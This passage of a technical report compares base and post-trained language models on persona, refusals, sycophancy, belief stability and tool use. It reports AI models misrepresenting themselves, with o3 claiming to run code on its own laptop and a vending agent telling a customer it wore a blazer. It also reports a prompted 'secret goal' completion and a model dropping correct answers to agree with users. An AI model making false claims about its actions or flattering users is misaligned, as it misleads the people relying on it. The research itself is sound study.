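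Post-trained models can also repeat common ideas about AI when a prompt leads toward them. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4, ending with the words "my secret goal of", and the model completed it with "making paperclips". A machine that turns everything into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in the model's post-training encouraged this goal.

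Post-trained models also sometimes describe themselves as if they were human. OpenAI's o3 has described running code on its own MacBook, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Post-training makes the model usually speak as the assistant, but it does not fully determine what kind of being the assistant is.

The small LessWrong experiment that fed Llama-3-8B its own output offers a little direct evidence about self-talk. In 20 control runs of 20 rounds each, with no instruction in the prompt, a search for phrases about roles or goals found only one match. Role language appeared consistently only when the prompt mentioned an assistant. When the prompt also contained a greeting from a user, one output was "The assistant is the name of the assistant."

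This fits the idea that the prompt selects the speaker, but the search only matched strings, so it could not distinguish a model that had taken on a role from one copying the word "assistant" from its prompt. The output also drifted to other subjects in later rounds, so a few words about an assistant did not give the model a lasting persona.

Post-training doesn't guarantee a stable persona throughout a conversation either. The work on the Assistant Axis found that some kinds of conversation, such as emotional ones, moved post-trained models away from the assistant end of the axis and made them behave less like assistants. To compare how long base and post-trained models keep a persona, an operator could ask each model the same questions about itself at intervals during a long conversation and record when its answers stop matching the description.

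### A model trained on text from before 1931

One way to study a base model without chatbot transcripts is to use text written before there were any chatbots. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a base model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They then taught it to converse without existing chat transcripts or instruction data, which would have brought in modern knowledge and modern expectations of an assistant. According to Levine and colleagues, the training had three stages:

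1. They extracted pairs of requests and responses from old reference works with a regular structure, including etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of fables. They used these pairs for instruction tuning in a simple chat format.
2. They generated new requests, such as to summarize a document or continue a conversation, and had the model answer them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, which then served as data for direct preference optimization. On a separate set of requests, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
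3. They had talkie converse with Claude Opus 4.6, kept the better conversations and used them for a final round of instruction tuning.

An etiquette manual can therefore supply the basic pattern of a request and a fitting response. It did not provide enough practice to make a good assistant, as the model was rated 2.0 at the start of the second stage. Most of the measured improvement came from training with a modern chatbot as the judge, which also introduced modern habits. After this stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles", the numbered and bulleted lists typical of web articles.

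The pretraining text also includes some later documents that the filtering software missed, and the 13-billion-parameter model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. But a few stray documents from the 1940s would not include examples of how a chatbot describes itself.

The conversational version of talkie can't show what persona a model would have without modern influence, since two Claude models helped shape it, so the base version is more useful for that purpose. Levine and colleagues also trained a base model with the same architecture and amount of computation on modern web text. It is available for controlled comparisons on talkie-lm, the project's Hugging Face page. Giving both base models ANIMA's self-description and the same questions would help show how much of the stock AI talk comes from the modern web.

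### Refusals in base models

Post-training makes refusals more common, but base models also refuse some harmful requests, depending partly on the layout of the prompt. Shimo4228's base model responded to a harmful request by writing an article, but in a 2024 experiment, three base models refused an average of 48 percent of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90 percent for their post-trained versions. The experiment used a conversational layout and always picked the most likely next token. It tested Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and the first LLaMA (7 billion).

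A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals phrased differently and counts replies that decline for reasons other than harm. LLaMA's refusals were often short and blunt, and some amounted to saying that the speaker didn't understand or didn't know how to help. The 48 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often a base model objects to harm.

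Researchers disagreed about what caused the results. One explanation was that the models had learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts in their pretraining text. Another was that the developers' own choices had caused the refusals. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data, which left fewer examples of anyone complying with a harmful request. According to the Qwen2 technical report, that model's pretraining data included instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models. Qwen 1.5 may have had a similar mix.

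Both explanations fit poorly with the first LLaMA, which refused about half of the requests although its training data predate ChatGPT. The critic who had stressed the developers' choices withdrew that argument after seeing this result, but maintained that filtered and synthetic data probably explain why newer base models refuse more fluently. Ordinary web text is a simpler possible source for the rest of the refusal behavior, since people often write that they can't help with something or don't know how.

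A further test with Pythia-12B, whose training data also predate ChatGPT, shows how much refusals depend on the prompt. When the prompt only labeled the user and the assistant, this base model refused 13 percent of the harmful requests. With an added introduction describing a "helpful, detailed, and polite" assistant, it refused all of them, though it again justified many of these refusals by claiming incompetence. One participant in the discussion suggested that a base model would give far fewer scruples to a character introduced as a henchman, which would also fit the persona account.

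The three sources can all contribute at once, and how much each contributes probably differs from model to model. To measure this, a developer would have to train otherwise identical base models with and without chatbot transcripts, and with and without safety filtering. The range from 13 to 100 percent matters more to an operator, because a base model's refusals depend too much on the wording around the request to serve as a safeguard.

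Post-training can make refusal less dependent on the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a plain document with instructions for producing a biological weapon, the model changed the subject every time, even though the text had no chat layout or assistant.

### Agreement with a wrong answer

Teeple's reasons for giving up his post-trained model included flattery. Researchers use the word sycophancy both for flattery and for dropping a correct answer to agree with the user. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce the second behavior.

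They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and engineering. In one version of each prompt, the user stated a belief in a particular wrong answer. Of the questions that the model reliably answered correctly without this opinion, it gave up the correct answer on 32.8 percent in response to at least one wrong suggestion. The team then took the internal activations from the run without the opinion and copied them, one piece at a time, into the run with it. If $\Delta$ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the suggested one, the effect of a piece is:

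$$\text{effect} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

An effect of 0 means copying the piece changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully undid the opinion's influence. The opinion began to influence the model around layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer only from layer 17 onward. A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion, and a different set in the later layers retrieved whichever answer the model gave.

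These early heads do more than copy a letter from the prompt. When the user described the wrong answer instead of naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as when the user named it. None of the ten met the paper's criteria for an induction head.

The team repeated the analysis on the base version of the same model. They had to change the prompt because "I believe" presupposes a user and an assistant, a convention the base model had not been trained to follow. They therefore gave both versions the wrong answer as a bare statement, "The answer is (B)." The post-trained version still received it inside its chat template.

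| Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B | Shared among the ten strongest | Correlation of effects | Average effect, base | Average effect, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early heads, which carry the stated answer | 7 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Late heads, which retrieve an answer | 9 of 10 | 0.96 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

Most of the mechanism thus exists before post-training, which barely changes answer retrieval but strengthens the influence of a stated answer. The size of that increase is less certain because the averages for the early heads cover only the ten that were strongest in the post-trained model, which favors that model. Across all early heads, Chen and colleagues found that effects in the post-trained model rose by 1.33 for each unit in the base model, which suggests a smaller increase than the doubling in the table.

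Repeating a stated answer is a good prediction for a base model, because a document that contains an answer before a question usually contains the same answer after it. It becomes sycophancy when the answer comes from a user who is wrong and the operator wants the truth. Returning to the base model would probably weaken this kind of agreement without removing it. The comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't measure how often the base model agrees this way. It also doesn't directly measure flattery, the part of sycophancy that bothered Teeple.

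### How firmly a model holds its beliefs

A model can rate two statements as equally likely even if other information would shift one rating more easily than the other. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile.

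To measure this difference, they trained a classifier on a model's internal activations. For each statement, the classifier estimates the probabilities that the model treats it as true, false or neither. The "neither" category includes statements about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. A statement counts as a belief if "true" is its most probable category. The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs.

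The team then paired each belief $P$ with every other statement $x$ that the model does not treat as false, and had a second classifier rate the sentence "Given $x$, $P$." The stability of a belief is the share of these pairings in which it stays above the threshold:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

If a model doesn't reject 1,000 other statements and a belief stays above the threshold alongside 880 of them, the belief's stability is 0.88. Post-trained models typically had an average stability of 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

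Dies and colleagues compared 12 post-trained models with their base versions in all three subjects, using only statements that both versions believed. The post-trained version was more stable on average in 28 of the 36 comparisons, but the difference varied widely. On the locations of cities, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B was substantially more stable than the post-trained version, while a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model showed the opposite pattern. A fair coin would give 28 or more heads in 36 tosses less than once in a thousand tries, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But each model appears three times and several belong to the same family, so the evidence is weaker than that probability implies.

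A model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and a belief's stability only loosely predicts behavior. In a separate test, the team asked models whether statements were true, then challenged each answer three times, as a disagreeing user might. They compared pairs of beliefs that the model rated about equally likely. In 30 of 36 combinations of post-trained model and subject, the probability of the original answer moved more, on average, for the less stable belief, but most of the individual differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

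In base models, the differences were smaller still and clustered around zero. The base models received the conversation as a plain transcript, and pretraining covers disagreement from a user much less than instruction tuning does. The result may therefore reflect the base models' difficulty with the conversation more than a weakness in the measure. An operator can't assume that a base model will keep a belief with a high stability score when a user argues against it.

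## Tool calls and multi-step tasks

A harness runs a tool call only if it is written in one exact format. It treats everything else as ordinary text, even though a person could usually understand a call in the wrong format. Tests of agents depend on this step too, so a base model can fail every task because of formatting errors before the test measures the ability it was designed to measure.

### Zero out of 99 on ContractBench

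*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow the rules attached to what their tools return. A cloud service may issue a download link that soon expires, or a login token that the agent must send back unchanged. In one example, three links expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds and each download takes 8 seconds, so an agent that leaves the 10-second link until last will be too late. The benchmark has 33 tasks built around such rules. It runs on a simulated clock and grades the log of requests that reached the server, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming to have done the work.

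Every model attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 77.8 percent, and the post-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B reached 56.6 percent. Every base model in the test, including the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, scored zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that models acquire the ability to complete these tasks in post-training.

Their appendix gives a simpler reason for the zeros. Base models have no chat template or tool-call format, so they wrote free-form text where the tasks required tool calls. The grading program put all of these attempts in its catch-all category, "other". The zeros therefore don't show whether the models can plan around a deadline, because a model that can would get the same result if it wrote its requests in a form the harness doesn't recognize.

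Five post-trained models also scored zero: DeepSeek-R1, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and three sizes of Qwen2.5 up to 32 billion parameters. The small Qwen3.5 wrote valid tool calls but stopped after one or two failed, and the program labelled its attempts "other" as well. The post-trained model did no better than its base model in four of the nine pairs, although Wang and colleagues write that it did better in every pair they could compare.

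They also list a tenth base model, "Phi-4 Base", with a score of zero, but the checkpoint they give, microsoft/phi-4, is the name of Microsoft's post-trained chat model. The entry therefore belongs with the post-trained models that scored zero.

Comparing three versions of GPT-5 gives better evidence that post-training affects more than format. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 share one pretrained base model. All three can call tools, so a missing format can't explain why GPT-5 succeeded in 70.7 percent of attempts, GPT-5.1 in 48.5 percent and GPT-5.2 in 74.7 percent. About half of GPT-5.1's failures involved a wrong or altered value, a mistake that GPT-5 rarely made.

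### Activations that identify the right tool

A model may represent which tool a request needs but still not write the tool's name. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these two abilities on requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a set of tests in which a model must pick a function from a list and call it.

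For each tool, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt over requests that needed that tool. They then compared a new request's activations with each average and picked the tool with the closest one. The table shows how often this method found the right tool and how often the model itself wrote the right name.

| Model | Wrote the right tool | Activations identified the right tool |
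|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 2% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 5% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B, post-trained | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 90% | 53% |

The base models wrote the right tool name less often than random guessing would. Each request came with about four tools on average, so picking one at random would be right more than a quarter of the time. The models probably failed to name any listed tool in most cases.

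The high figures in the last column may reflect only what the request is about, rather than a choice of tool by the base models. The same method identified the right tool 81 percent of the time from the request alone when applied to a small text encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers. In post-trained models, Wu and colleagues could often switch a call to another tool by adding the difference between the two tools' average activations, which suggests that these activations help to determine the call. Their most detailed tests of this effect used only post-trained models, so it remains unclear whether the activations play the same role in base models.

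Format explains part of the gap in some models. The base version of Qwen3-4B improved from 58 to 80 percent when the prompt included the opening of a JSON tool call. The same opening didn't help the Gemma base models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, which stayed below 4 percent. But on a simpler list of 15 made-up tools, again with the call opened in the prompt, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma base model named the right tool for 10 of 15 requests. BFCL describes its tools in JSON schemas, and how tools are described may matter as much to a base model as the format of the answer.

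### A harness built for base models

Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, built a harness that works with any base model. It presents the task as a plain-text document, lets the model continue it, and converts the continuation back into a tool call. The prompt has five parts:

1. The benchmark's own instructions come first.
2. A catalog lists the tools, each written as a Python function signature with a short description of its parameters.
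3. An instruction explains how to call a tool, by writing a JSON list inside a fenced block labelled as a tool call.
4. The conversation so far follows, with headings that mark the user's words, the assistant's words and the output of tools.
5. The prompt ends with an assistant heading, so the model begins writing in that role.

For a weather tool, the model might read the first line below and write the second:

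```
def get_weather(city: str, day: str = "today") -> dict

[{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo"}}]
```

Oh and colleagues mixed Python and JSON because base models in their preliminary tests read tool definitions best in Python but wrote JSON most reliably. The parameter names are the same in both. The instruction shows the format with placeholders instead of a real call, so the initial prompt has no sample search like the one ANIMA's model copied.

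After the model writes a tool call, the most natural continuation is the call's result. Shimo4228's base model similarly invented the files in a terminal session. Unless a harness stops the model after the call, it can write a plausible temperature for Oslo and give it to the user, although the weather service never ran.

The harness prevents this with three stop sequences. Two are the headings for tool output and for the user, so generation ends as soon as the model starts either section. The third is the mark that closes the tool-call block, which guards against the model repeating the block. The third sequence had to be adjusted for the Qwen3.5 base models on BFCL because they often wrote a sentence before the block. The mark that opened the block then also matched the stop sequence, which would have ended the reply before the call.

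After a call, the harness runs the tool, adds the real result under its heading and prompts the model to continue. If a reply contains no tool-call block, the harness takes it as the final answer and ends the task.

Oh and colleagues measured the effect by running eight base models with and without the harness on three benchmarks. Without the harness, each base model received the chat template and tool-call parser of its post-trained version, much as it would if an operator changed only the model name. The BFCL tasks they used are conversations with several requests, and a program checks the state that the tool calls leave behind. In WebShop, the model searches a simulated store and has to buy a product that matches every detail of a request. ACEBench mostly contains shorter tool-use problems.

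| Tasks solved | Without the harness | With the harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, on one attempt | 5.59% | 15.63% | +10.04 |
| BFCL, within 32 attempts | 15.19% | 49.13% | +33.94 |
| WebShop, on one attempt | 6.32% | 9.73% | +3.41 |
| WebShop, within 32 attempts | 39.48% | 49.15% | +9.67 |
| ACEBench, on one attempt | 44.24% | 42.63% | −1.61 |
| ACEBench, within 32 attempts | 89.25% | 87.69% | −1.56 |

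Six of the eight base models scored zero on BFCL without the harness. With it, one of those six, Gemma 4 31B, solved 32.8 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 86.5 percent within 32 attempts. The other two base models, both from the Qwen3.5 family, could already write usable calls in the native format. The harness raised the larger model's single-attempt score from 18.9 to 33.8 percent but lowered the smaller model's from 25.9 to 14.9 percent.

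The base version of Ministral 3 14B scored zero on ContractBench, but this is weak evidence about its ability. It also scored zero on BFCL until it had the harness, with which it solved 47 percent of the tasks within 32 attempts. The base version of Qwen3.5-4B could call tools without help, yet both it and its post-trained version failed every ContractBench task. Those tasks were probably too hard for both. Running ContractBench through a similar harness would show whether each base model failed because it lacked a harness or because the tasks were too hard.

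The same harness lowered post-trained models' average single-attempt score on BFCL from 42.8 to 16.3 percent, and Gemma 4 31B's score from 78.0 to 7.5 percent. In their main comparison, Oh and colleagues therefore gave the base models the harness and left the post-trained models in their usual format.

### One attempt and 128 attempts

That comparison covered 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with 3 to 35 billion parameters. Each model made 128 attempts at each of 1,470 tasks, for a total of more than five million rollouts. The team scored them in three ways. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If $c$ of a model's $n$ attempts at a task were successful, the estimates for that task are:

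$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fractions give the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all failures or all successes. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

Two models can rank in opposite orders on these measures. For example, one might have a 20 percent chance of solving each of ten tasks, while the other always solves five of them and never solves the other five.

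| Measure | 20% chance on every task | Certain on five tasks, hopeless on five |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 20% | 50% |
| Pass@8 | 83% | 50% |
| Pass^8 | 0.0003% | 50% |

The first model's pass@8 is $1 - 0.8^8$, and its pass^8 is $0.2^8$. The first model overtakes the second at four attempts, when its chance of at least one success reaches 59 percent. More attempts don't help the second model because every attempt has the same outcome.

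Real base models behave somewhat like the first model, and post-trained ones somewhat like the second. In all 24 comparisons for which Oh and colleagues report single-attempt scores, the post-trained version scored higher. It was also far more consistent. No base model solved more than 1.7 percent of any benchmark's tasks in every one of 128 attempts, while the post-trained Gemma 4 31B solved 84.9 percent of ACEBench tasks every time.

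With 128 attempts, the base version solved more tasks in 26 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs. Some of these leads are tiny. A lead counts as clear in the table if its 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero.

| Benchmark | Base version solved more | Clear leads for the base version | Post-trained version solved more | Clear leads for the post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 3 of 14 | 1 | 11 of 14 | 9 |
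| WebShop | 11 of 14 | 9 | 3 of 14 | 3 |
| ACEBench | 12 of 14 | 8 | 2 of 14 | 1 |

The base models' advantage is common, but it depends on the task and on model size, and it mostly disappears on BFCL. When results were averaged over the largest model in each family, the base versions moved ahead after about 22 attempts. The smallest base models never caught up on average because they lacked basic skills, such as writing a well-formed tool call, that post-training had given their counterparts.

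Gemma 4 31B shows what happened to individual tasks:

| Benchmark and version | Solved in all 128 attempts | Solved in some attempts | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, base | 0% | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| WebShop, post-trained | 26.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| BFCL, base | 0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| BFCL, post-trained | 74.0% | 9.5% | 16.5% |

Post-training probably makes the model's most likely approach to a task even more likely, so nearly every attempt succeeds if that approach works and repeats the same mistake if it doesn't. On BFCL, most operators would accept losing 7 percent of the tasks to make 74 percent of them reliable. The tradeoff looks worse on WebShop, where the base version was already ahead after about three attempts.

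Oh and colleagues tested whether a higher temperature would restore the lost variety, using temperatures of up to 1.3 on the largest post-trained model in each family. Raising the temperature usually helped when the model had many attempts, but it never improved the score on one attempt and sometimes lowered it. It had little effect on Gemma 4 31B.

The comparison has several limits. No model had more than 35 billion parameters, and the team turned off thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before acting. In a check with two large models on BFCL, thinking improved the post-trained versions, but the base versions still caught up given enough attempts. The tasks were also short. WebShop had a limit of 30 actions, and only 20 of ACEBench's 770 tasks were multi-turn. A project that takes hundreds of steps gives a base model far more chances to lose track of the task.

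The developers also don't disclose all of their training data, so the comparison can't show which stage of post-training caused the losses, or how many tool calls the base models had already seen. A separate experiment by Oh and colleagues gives more direct evidence about reinforcement learning. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, and trained it further on two puzzle games with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, success on one attempt rose from 20.7 to 46.5 percent, but the share of puzzles solved within 128 attempts fell from 76.6 to 55.0 percent. In FrozenLake, where the player crosses a slippery grid, success on one attempt rose from 26.3 to 63.7 percent, and the share solved within 128 attempts fell from 89.1 to 74.1 percent.

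### The sharpening tax

Researchers call this concentration on a few approaches sharpening. To put a number on its cost, Oh and colleagues first measure how much a model gains from repeated attempts. With a limit of $K$ attempts, they add up the distance between the final score and the score at each smaller number of attempts:

$$A(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big[\text{pass@}K - \text{pass@}k\big], \qquad S(K) = \frac{A(K)}{(K-1)(1 - \text{pass@}1)}$$

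$A(K)$ is the average number of failed attempts before the first success, counting tasks the model never solves within the limit as zero. $S(K)$ rescales $A(K)$ to between 0 and 1 based on how much room for improvement the first attempt left. The sharpening tax is the base model's value minus the post-trained model's.

In the example with ten tasks and a limit of eight attempts, the model with a 20 percent chance on every task has an $A(8)$ of 1.99 and an $S(8)$ of 0.35. The other model scores zero on both because it solves each task either on the first attempt or never. If post-training had turned the first model into the second, the tax would be 1.99 on the raw scale and 0.35 on the rescaled one.

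With 128 attempts, the rescaled tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations. The name "tax" is misleading in some of these cases, because a positive value only means that the post-trained model gains less from retrying than the base model does. It may gain less because it usually succeeds the first time. On BFCL, the base version of Gemma 4 12B solved 47 percent of the tasks within 128 attempts, while its post-trained version solved 60.5 percent on every attempt. The tax was positive even though the post-trained version was better at any number of attempts. In 12 of the 36 combinations with a positive tax, the post-trained version solved more tasks within 128 attempts. An operator therefore also needs pass@k to tell whether post-training has made the model unable to solve some tasks.

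The tax can be estimated from a few attempts. Its value after 8 attempts on half of the tasks predicted its value after 32 attempts on the other half fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.85. For each task, Oh and colleagues also gave both versions 32 trial attempts, estimated the tax and used it to choose which version would continue. In five of six comparisons, each averaged over four models, this method solved more tasks within 128 attempts than the post-trained version alone, by up to 13.6 percentage points. The trial attempts take extra compute, and the method requires a way to tell which of them succeeded.

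A change to reinforcement learning can reduce the loss. The model learns little from a problem if every attempt fails, so Oh and colleagues keep a running estimate of the model's success rate on each problem during training. They raise the temperature for problems the model usually fails, to encourage different approaches, and lower it for problems the model usually solves.

Compared with PPO at a fixed temperature, this increased success in Sokoban from 46.5 to 61.1 percent on one attempt and from 55.0 to 69.7 percent within 128 attempts. The gains in FrozenLake were smaller, from 63.7 to 65.0 percent on one attempt and from 74.1 to 80.0 percent within 128. Results varied considerably among the five training runs per method. Even the improved models solved fewer puzzles within 128 attempts than the starting model, so the change prevented only part of the loss.

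### Why an unattended agent needs consistency

An agent that works alone has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and the agent can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task with probability $p^{20}$. At 95 percent per step, it finishes 36 percent of its tasks, and at 99 percent, it finishes 82 percent. To finish 95 percent of them, it would need about 99.7 percent per step.

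Real agents can notice and correct some errors, but one error can cause others, and a failed call left in the transcript makes the model more likely to repeat it. Either way, a small difference in reliability per step becomes a large difference over a long task. The base models' higher scores with many attempts help little here, because an attempt at a long task succeeds only if every step does.

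Retrying can help if the harness can check each step. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success and the agent gets up to eight attempts per step, a step succeeds 99.6 percent of the time and a 20-step task succeeds 92 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the agent with a 95 percent success rate per step and no retries. A base model could work well in such a system if the checker were reliable and failed attempts did no harm.

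Programming tasks with good tests come close to meeting these conditions, because the harness can discard a failed change and start again. An agent can't so easily undo an email or a refund. Some systems also penalize retries. Several ContractBench tasks limit how often the agent may contact a service, so an agent that keeps retrying too soon makes its situation worse.

The benchmarks that Oh and colleagues used come with a perfect checker. WebShop, for example, has a record of which product the imaginary customer wanted, which a real store would not have. Without any checker, an operator who generates 128 attempts and picks one at random gets the same success rate as with a single attempt, but uses 128 times the compute.

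An imperfect checker is often not good enough either. Suppose it accepts every correct result but also 5 percent of the wrong ones, and the harness returns the first result it accepts. If the model solves a task on 20 percent of its attempts, 17 percent of the returned results will be wrong. A task that it solves once in 128 attempts still gets full credit in the score at 128 attempts, but 86 percent of the results returned for it will be wrong.

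## Restoring assistant behaviour without full post-training

The agent harness gave base models a tool-call format without changing their weights. Other researchers have tried to supply the rest of an assistant's behavior with a prompt, a few rules or a small amount of training. If three examples in a prompt can bring out a behavior, the base model already had most of what it needed to produce it.

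### Where base and post-trained models disagree

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured the difference between the two kinds of model one token at a time:

1. The post-trained model answers a request, always picking its most likely token.
2. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the request and the answer so far, and ranks every token in the vocabulary.
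3. The researchers look up the rank of the token that the post-trained model chose. They call the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is lower than that.

Across 1,000 requests, 77.7 percent of the tokens generated by the chat version of Llama-2-7B were the base model's most likely token, and 92.2 percent were among its top three. The remaining tokens, about 8 percent, count as shifted. In a comparison of three pairs of models, the shifted share was 5 to 7 percent.

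The shifted tokens were mostly matters of style, such as greetings and thanks, "However", the "Here" that introduces a list, the "sorry" and "cannot" of a refusal, and the "Remember" that opens a closing reminder. The base model usually supplied the facts. In one answer about a dog breed, it ranked both the name "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight first. The two models also agreed on more tokens later in an answer.

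This method makes the base model look more capable than it is on its own, because the base model always continues text that the post-trained model has written. With a 77.7 percent chance of agreement at each position, a base model choosing its own tokens would match the first ten only 8 percent of the time. After its first different choice, it may be writing another kind of document. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, but the other 5 percent could still be very hard to correct.

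### Three examples in the prompt

Lin and colleagues next tried to get the base model to produce the missing tokens by prompting it. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens of fixed text before each request. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three sample requests with answers. One request is about renewable energy, one asks for advice in the role of a detective, and one asks how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers restate the question in a friendly way, list numbered points where appropriate, and end with a summary. The answer about the friend explains the ethical problem and suggests other ways to deal with the theft. The serving software can process the fixed text once and reuse the result.

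GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. ChatGPT used the same scale to rate the answers to 200 harmful requests on safety.

| Model and method | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base, simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
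| Llama-2-70B base, simple template | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B base, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B, chat version | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B base, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct version | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |

The style of the examples accounted for much of the difference. With ordinary, plainly written examples, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. The scoring also favors URIAL somewhat because it includes clarity, depth and engagement, which the researchers wrote the sample answers to display.

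*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on more models with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. URIAL scored higher than post-training only on the first request, and only for two models from Lin and colleagues' original test. With newer models it scored lower, especially on the follow-up request.

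| Base model | First request: URIAL | First request: post-trained | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Some of URIAL's success came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first request, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. An operator can therefore get a fair part of the benefit by changing these two settings, though a repetition penalty has the drawbacks described earlier.

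Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the description of the assistant from the prompt made no clear difference, while removing examples lowered the score on the first request. This contradicts Teeple's rule that descriptions work and examples get copied. The sample answers mattered more than the sample requests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on the first request with no examples, 6.83 with only the answers, 4.48 with only the requests, and 6.95 with both. A prompt of unanswered requests presumably looks like a list of questions, so a base model would continue it with another question.

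Follow-up scores are weak for a similar reason. URIAL's examples all end after one exchange, so they don't show the model how to treat an earlier reply. Extending them to two exchanges raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original examples and adding three two-part ones under a separate heading raised it to 6.71, which closes more than half of the gap to the post-trained version.

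First-request scores leveled off after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt, and long prompts of one-exchange examples pushed follow-up scores below those of the base model with no examples. Training the models on the same one-exchange examples instead raised follow-up scores. Training seems to teach something more general than the layout of the examples, which a base model tends to imitate when it reads them in a prompt. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) found the same weakness in conversations with several turns, where prompting beat instruction tuning for a 70-billion-parameter model but did worse at 7 and 13 billion.

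### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues asked which part of instruction tuning a model needs. They took LIMA, a set of 1,030 requests with carefully chosen responses, and deleted the requests. They then trained the model on each response after an empty user turn, so nothing in the data connected a response to a request.

The trained model was compared with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. A language model judged pairs of answers, and the win rates were adjusted for length. The trained version of Llama-2-7B won 43.3 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean equal quality, and the untrained base model won 2.4 percent. Some training responses begin by restating the request, which might have taught the model how requests relate to responses, but rewriting those responses barely changed the result for a second model, OLMo-7B.

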